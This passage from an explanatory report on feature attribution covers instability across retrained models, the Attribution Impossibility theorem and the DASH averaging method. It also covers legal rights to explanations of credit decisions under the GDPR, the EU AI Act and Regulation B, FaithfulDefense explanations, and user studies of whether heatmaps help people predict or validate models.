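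Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. One solution is to give a person several attributions. The person in the middle would then learn that both directions work, which is more accurate than any single score. The difficulty comes from reducing alternatives to one map, as it does for photographs with several sufficient regions.

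### Equally accurate models with different maps

The results so far concern a fixed model, but lenders and hospitals retrain their models. Two training runs on the same data can produce equally accurate models that rely on different features, which researchers call the Rashomon effect.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on three tabular and two image datasets. In each pool they varied one source of randomness: the initial weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. They compared two networks' maps for an input only when the networks had similar accuracy and predicted the same class for it. They made the maps with four attribution methods, including the gradient and Integrated Gradients.

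The maps could differ even when the predictions agreed. On the tabular data, varying the initial weights generally led to the least agreement about the most important features. On images, the three sources of randomness differed less in their effect. Apicella and colleagues also found that more near-optimal models did not necessarily mean more disagreement, so the number of good models is a poor guide to how much to trust a map.

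*Signal or noise?* (2026) compares maps from networks that classify electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Maps from networks that differed only in their random seed had an average correlation of 0.52. The average was only 0.57 even for recognising normal heart rhythm, a simple task in which few parts of the recording should matter. The paper relates this to implementation invariance, but that condition applies only to networks with identical outputs. Networks of similar accuracy can differ in their outputs, so each map could still describe its own network faithfully.

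### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this instability into a theorem about rankings of features. They define three properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives feature j a higher score than feature k, the ranking places j above k.
- **Stable:** the same ranking applies to every model in the class.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair of features, with no ties. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.

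The theorem requires that for some pair of features j and k, one model in the class scores j higher and another scores k higher. A complete ranking has to place one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it also applies to the model that scores k higher. But a ranking faithful to that model would place k above j, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a formal proof language. The central theorem assumes only that models with opposite orders exist. Lean can't establish that such models exist for a particular dataset, so they need a second argument that the theorem matters in practice.

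That argument involves correlated features. Suppose two are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the statistical pattern in the data unchanged. Then for any model that favours one, swapping their roles produces an equally accurate model that favours the other. The paper's subtitle refers only to collinearity, or strong correlation, but this argument also needs the features to be about equally useful. The paper's experiments confirm that correlation is not enough. The table shows how often two features swapped places in the rankings of retrained models.

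| Data | Features | Correlation (absolute) | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | Largest perimeter and largest area of cell nuclei | 0.98 | 48% |
| Breast tumours | Mean area and mean number of concave points | 0.82 | 2% |
| Simulated credit | Income and debt-to-income ratio | 0.99 | 8% |
| Simulated credit | Income and credit score | 0.98 | 0% |
| Lending Club loans | Age and length of credit history | 0.86 | Under 10% |

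A rate of 50% would mean the order is random, and only the first pair comes close to that. Caraker and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of a lender whose main reason for refusals alternates about equally between income and the debt-to-income ratio. In their simulation of such data, those two features changed places only 8% of the time.

Instability is still common. In a survey of 77 public datasets, the researchers trained 20 models of boosted decision trees on each and found that 68% of the datasets had at least one pair of correlated features whose order reversed more than 10% of the time. Datasets with more features have more pairs, so they are more likely to count as unstable by this measure. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

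Neural networks were less stable than boosted trees. On the tumour data, 87% of all pairs were unstable for the networks, compared with 37% for the trees. Some of this instability could have come from the random sampling behind the SHAP scores, so the researchers explained a single network 20 times with different samples. Only 11% of pairs were unstable. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2025) offers tests that control this sampling noise and guarantee the top-ranked features with high probability. These tests can establish the right ranking for one model but can't show whether another model will share it.

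Fixing the random seed hides the instability without removing it. Without random sampling of rows and columns, the boosted trees were identical every time. When the researchers instead trained them on different 80% samples of the data, 45 pairs were unstable, compared with 67 when the randomness came from the training procedure.

### From rankings of features to reasons for refusals

The theorem was designed for global scores, such as average absolute SHAP values, but its proof also works for one applicant's scores, as long as two models rank that applicant's features differently.

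Caraker and colleagues also argue that per-decision rankings are on average at least as unstable as global ones, because averaging over cases removes noise. However, their argument assumes that averaging leaves the gap in importance between two features unchanged. For an applicant with exceptionally high debt, the gap between debt and the other features may be much larger than average, and debt would then rank first in every model.

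Their simulation of loan refusals included five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated features. For 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models produced the explanation. The result depends heavily on the design. In another of their credit examples, no main reasons changed at correlations of 0.5 to 0.7, and 28% changed at 0.9.

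These findings don't make any single explanation false. An explanation that cites salary is correct if the model in use relied on salary. But an applicant may take it to mean that salary is what matters for repayment, when the data may support bonus just as well.

Caraker and colleagues describe an earlier theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is wrong because SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Bilodeau's theorem limits what can be inferred from a map about the same model at other inputs, while Caraker's limits how far a ranking carries over to other models.

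### What averaging over models gains and loses

Since the three properties conflict, Caraker and colleagues suggest giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains several models with different seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP score in each model, and averages the results across models. If two features are interchangeable, their averages approach each other as the number of models grows, and the result is a tie.

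Exact ties are unlikely with a limited number of models, so in practice a statistical test has to decide when to report one:

Z = |average difference between the two scores| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M)

where M is the number of models. A value below 1.96 counts as a tie.

Averaging across models makes rankings more stable. On artificial data with correlated features, pairs of features changed order in 16% to 19% of comparisons between single models, and in 3% to 4% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. A method that leaves a pair unranked when its confidence intervals overlap had even fewer reversals, but it ranked only about 22 of the 40 pairs.

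Close pairs can require many more models. For the perimeter and area of the tumour nuclei, the rate of reversals was 45% with single models, 30% with averages of 25 and 0% with averages of 50. The last figure probably means little. The researchers had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 would contain the same ones. Their formula for reducing reversals to 5% is

number of models = 2.71 × (σ/Δ)²

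where Δ is the average difference between the two scores and σ is its standard deviation. For this pair Δ/σ is about 0.15, which gives 120 models.

The greater loss is in faithfulness to the model that made the decision, because DASH changes only the explanation and the lender still uses one of the models. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are almost always equal, so model P, which uses only x₁, is as accurate as model Q, which uses only x₂. An applicant has −2 on both features, and the baseline is 0.

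| Model | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Output | Output if only x₁ rises to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = x₁ | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Q = x₂ | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Average of P and Q | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The models' predictions agree for this applicant and nearly everyone else in the data, but differ when one feature changes without the other, which is the case somebody seeking advice wants to know about. If the lender uses P, the averaged map is wrong about both features, because raising x₁ helps twice as much as the map shows and raising x₂ doesn't help at all.

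Caraker and colleagues recommend telling refused applicants that income and the debt-to-income ratio are "jointly the primary risk factors". This is a reasonable summary of what the data support, but it could be false of the model that refused the loan. For debugging a model in use, they advise reporting that model's own scores alongside the average, with a warning about instability.

A lender could avoid the mismatch by also making decisions with the averaged model. Because SHAP is linear, the average of several models' signed maps is the exact map of a model that averages their outputs, as the last row of the table shows. The explanation would then be faithful to the decision and would change less with retraining. This equality does not generally hold for DASH's own scores, because DASH removes the signs before averaging.

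## What people affected by a decision need from an explanation

People who are denied a loan may want to check the lender's data for mistakes, challenge the decision or find out what would get them approved next time. EU and US law gives them a right to some kind of explanation. The law doesn't mention attribution maps, so whether a map is enough depends on how courts and regulators interpret general words such as "meaningful" and "specific".

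### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes the case. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second Austrian court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, what the company must provide.

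The company's explanation resembled a global map. According to the full judgment, published in the legal database BAILII, Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had reached the opposite result.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed an explanation much closer to a per-decision map. The company would disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. It would also list scores it calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation against them.

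The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It ruled that people can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a specific result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that for a credit profile it could be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

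A general description of the model would probably not satisfy this standard. The right exists to let people contest the particular decision made about them, and the Court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the actual assessment differed from the one based on equal weighting. The words "actually applied" also seem to exclude an explanation that is merely plausible.

An attribution map could be too complex to understand or too simple to be accurate. The exact linear summary of an image classifier has a weight for every input value, so it is about as hard to understand as the formula the Court rejected. A list of the three highest-scoring features is easy to read but may not describe what the model did.

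The Court suggested explaining how different data would have changed the decision, but a map doesn't directly contain this information. The first loan applicant, for example, would learn more if told that the lender would have approved the application with an income above 72 thousand, more than ten years in the job, or debt below 29% of income. For most models, the lender would have to run the model on changed data to get these figures.

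The right to an explanation covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect the person. Companies can't avoid it simply by citing trade secrets. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system. People can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken" (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The listed uses include credit assessment, according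 to the National Law Review. A general description of the system might explain its role but would leave out the main elements of the individual decision.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, although a July 2026 amendment to the Act makes this less clear than it looks. An annotated copy of the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, gives the August date. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the amendment kept the Act's general application date but moved the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The amending text, published by the Council of the European Union (2026), postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

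Article 86 may not have any practical effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act. Article 86 arguably doesn't need those rules, since it refers directly to Annex III, which already lists the uses. But for high-risk systems on the market before the postponed part applies, the amended Act covers operators only if the systems' designs change significantly after that date, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. On a literal reading, a private lender's current scoring system would be outside Article 86 until at least December 2027, and for longer if the lender does not significantly change the design.

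Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations, concludes that Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR right does. BEUC argues that the standard from the Austrian case should also apply to Article 86. It says that both laws use the phrase "meaningful information", but Article 86 refers to meaningful explanations. Its better argument is that both rights exist so that people can use other rights, such as the right to complain.

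On this view, an explanation should help people recognise when a company has used biased data, failed to validate its system properly or lacked effective human oversight. Even an accurate attribution map contains none of this information. BEUC wants official guidelines on what Article 86 requires.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific principal reasons when they refuse credit. It is not enough to tell applicants that they failed to meet the lender's internal standards or reach a qualifying score. A general description of the model would not be enough either, because the reasons must explain the particular refusal.

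The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used to publish guidance on how this duty applies to algorithms. It issued a circular on complex algorithms in 2022 and another in 2023 on the proper use of its sample forms for refusals. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) quotes the CFPB's former director, Rohit Chopra, who said in 2022 that the right to a specific explanation "is not diminished simply because a company uses a complex algorithm".

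The CFPB has withdrawn both circulars. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that it withdrew the first on 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second among the documents withdrawn with it. NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) notes that, in its withdrawal notice, the bureau did not question the content of any of the documents. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the regulation, so it does not depend on the circulars.

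Regulation B's official commentary has long required the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender considered or scored. For scoring systems, it describes two acceptable ways to choose the main reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed.

These are two different baselines, and they can give different answers. Suppose applicants who narrowly pass the loan model have an average income of 50 thousand, seven years in the job and debt at 43%, for a score of 0.1. The first applicant's shortfalls would then be:

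| Input | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who narrowly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Years in job | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Debt | −1.5 | −0.2 |

The first method identifies debt as the main reason for the refusal, and the second identifies time in the job. Both reasons are specific and accurate, and the commentary allows both methods. An applicant who receives only one reason would get a different idea of what to work on depending on which method was used.

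### True reasons from a hidden model

Lenders often want to keep their models secret, because a competitor who sends in enough test applications can build a copy. Explanations make copying easier. Zhong and colleagues designed a method called FaithfulDefense that gives each refused applicant a true reason while revealing as little of the model as possible.

It works for decision sets, which are lists of rules such as "refuse if income is below 5,000" or "refuse if the applicant is unemployed". The model refuses anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. Decision trees can be rewritten in this form, and so can additive models with stepped curves, which are common in credit scoring.

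Zhong and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it contains every condition of a rule that the applicant meets. It may contain further conditions too, as long as the applicant also meets them. If the rule is "income below 5,000", then "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under" is a faithful explanation for a 19-year-old. The program chooses the extra conditions so that as few past applicants as possible meet all of them:

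minimise the number of past applicants who match the explanation, adding at most l conditions

Suppose 200 past applicants had incomes below 5,000. Of these, 60 rented and 15 were aged 20 or under. The program would add the condition on age, because the explanation would then reveal the model's decision for 15 people instead of 200. If an earlier explanation already fits a new applicant, the program reuses it and reveals nothing more.

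One advantage of these explanations over attribution maps is that they guarantee the model would also refuse anyone who meets all the listed conditions. They don't guarantee that changing one of the conditions would help, since the applicant may also meet the conditions of another refusal rule. Zhong and colleagues would therefore add a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal.

The extra conditions are harder to defend. The 19-year-old might reasonably conclude that turning 21 would help, even though the model doesn't consider age. Zhong and colleagues reply that the lender could have split its rule in two, one for people of 20 or under and one for everyone else. The decisions would be the same, and the explanation would match a rule exactly. But this makes the reason for a refusal depend on how the lender writes its software. Citing age also fits poorly with the commentary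 on Regulation B, because the original model didn't score age. The method would be easier to justify if the lender marked which conditions came from the model, but that would reveal the rule it was trying to hide.

The researchers tested FaithfulDefense on three credit datasets, with an attacker who could send 2,000 applications. FaithfulDefense revealed the decisions for fewer refused applicants than quoting the rule itself or adding conditions at random did. On the two larger problems, from FICO and a German credit dataset, it also usually made the model harder to copy, and sometimes the copy was about as poor as if the attacker had received no explanations. The benefit was less clear on the third dataset. A fast version usually took less than 0.1 seconds per explanation.

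They also tested explanations as rules for predicting other decisions. In this test, a false positive is an applicant whom the model approves although the rule predicts a refusal.

| Method | FICO | German credit | Loan approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithfulDefense | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LIME | 19.78% | 15.71% | 3.33% |

The zeros follow from the definition, since an explanation that contains a whole rule can match only people the model refuses. LIME's rates show that its output is unsafe to read as a rule. They are weaker evidence that it misdescribes individual decisions, because LIME estimates how much each condition counts near one applicant, not whether the conditions guarantee a refusal. Zhong and colleagues left SHAP out of the comparison because its scores measure only how important the features are, not how the model combines them. SHAP scores therefore can't show a refused applicant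 how the features combined to produce the decision.

### Whether maps help people predict a model

If people understand a model, they should be able to predict its output. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) used this idea to test heatmaps on 64 people with a technical background. The participants had to predict whether a network would find a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs. For each, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results, which were correct for half of them. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. The researchers separately varied whether participants saw the network's scores for the ten most likely classes.

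People who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one extra correct answer out of 14. Class scores made no significant difference, and neither heatmaps nor scores made people more confident.

The network found the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, so someone who always answered that it would find the animal would have been right 71% of the time. Participants did worse, partly because they overestimated the network. They expected it to be correct in 67.3% of cases, but the researchers had chosen photographs on which it was correct only 42.9% of the time.

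The paper gives two sets of figures for the network's mistakes, one in its results and another in its conclusion. The two sets are consistent if the second covers only the people who saw heatmaps. The last column below, and the first figure in the column before it, are calculated on that assumption.

| What the network did | Everyone | With heatmaps | Without heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found an animal that was there | 79.4% | 79.6% | 79.1% |
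| Found an animal that wasn't there | 46.9% | 49.2% | 44.6% |
| Missed an animal | 36.7% | 43.8% | 29.6% |

If this is right, nearly all the benefit came on the photographs the network got wrong, where people need help most. Even with heatmaps, though, participants did no better than chance on these photographs. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design doesn't support firm conclusions about the separate types of result, because they didn't fully balance the order of the tasks and included no photographs in which the network correctly found nothing.

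The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people believed. The researchers asked participants which features the network responded to. With heatmaps, 83.9% of the features they named were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% without. People who saw heatmaps also mentioned background and colour less often. A heatmap can't highlight overall contrast or lighting, so it could lead people to neglect such properties even when they affect the result. The researchers couldn't establish whether this happened.

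The heatmaps in the study of structured attention graphs helped even less, and students who used them performed close to chance. Simple models are easier to predict. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which 1,250 people estimated a linear model's output more accurately when it had two inputs instead of eight and they could see its weights.

Explanations may help people correct a model. In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, people improved an email classifier after seeing how much each word counted. Ribeiro and colleagues' volunteers also improved a text classifier by deleting irrelevant words, but Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that this experiment had no comparison group without explanations. The volunteers might have recognised words such as "Posting" as irrelevant from a plain list.

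Explanations can also raise trust without justifying it. Lai and Tan asked people to identify deceptive reviews with a model's help, and found that highlighted words increased their trust in its predictions even when the highlighting was random. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that only collect opinions. In 2025, volunteers evaluating FaCT's concepts and annotators evaluating B-cos language models rated how easy the explanations were to understand, but did not have to predict or correct anything.

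### Explaining a diagnosis or validating the system

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods can't justify a decision about a single patient, and that thorough validation of the whole system matters more. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown they work.

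A heatmap may highlight the right part of a lung without showing what the network responded to there. A doctor who agrees with the diagnosis will tend to assume that the network responded to the disease.

How much a map adds to validation depends on how well it separates right diagnoses from wrong ones. Suppose tests show that a system is right for 95% of patients, and that its maps look sensible for 90% of its right diagnoses and 80% of its wrong ones. When a map looks sensible, the probability that the diagnosis is right is

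0.95 × 0.9 / (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 95.5%

The map raises the probability that the diagnosis is correct by only half a percentage point. If the maps looked sensible for only 20% of the wrong diagnoses, the probability would rise to 98.8%, and a doctor would have a good reason to look at them. Researchers can measure these rates for a particular system to find out how useful its maps are.

The calculation also assumes that doctors stay critical. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a study by Bussone and colleagues in which primary care physicians used a system to diagnose balance disorders. Those who received fuller explanations relied on it too much, even though they knew it could be wrong.

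One reply is that validation has limits too. A drug is the same substance in every hospital, but a network can fail when the scanners or patients change. The network that recognised COVID-19 from printed characters on X-rays could have done well on further images from the same sources, and heatmaps helped expose the problem. The example is a good argument for giving maps to developers and auditors. It is compatible with Ghassemi and colleagues' position, because finding a fault in a system is a different task from justifying one patient's diagnosis.

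Rudin agrees that post-hoc maps are inadequate for high-stakes decisions but concludes that people should use interpretable models instead. This is realistic for a risk score based on a few test results, where a doctor can check each step of the calculation, but much harder for X-rays. An interpretable model also needs validation, since a clear rule can still be medically wrong.

The strongest argument for individual explanations is that they can reveal mistakes in a patient's data. If someone has entered a patient's age as 74 instead of 47, a list of the data the system used could reveal the error even without scores, while the system's accuracy on other patients won't. An accurate map could suggest which entries to check first, but it can also mislead. In Shanklin and colleagues' lending example, the scores directed attention away from the two entries whose correction would have helped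 most.
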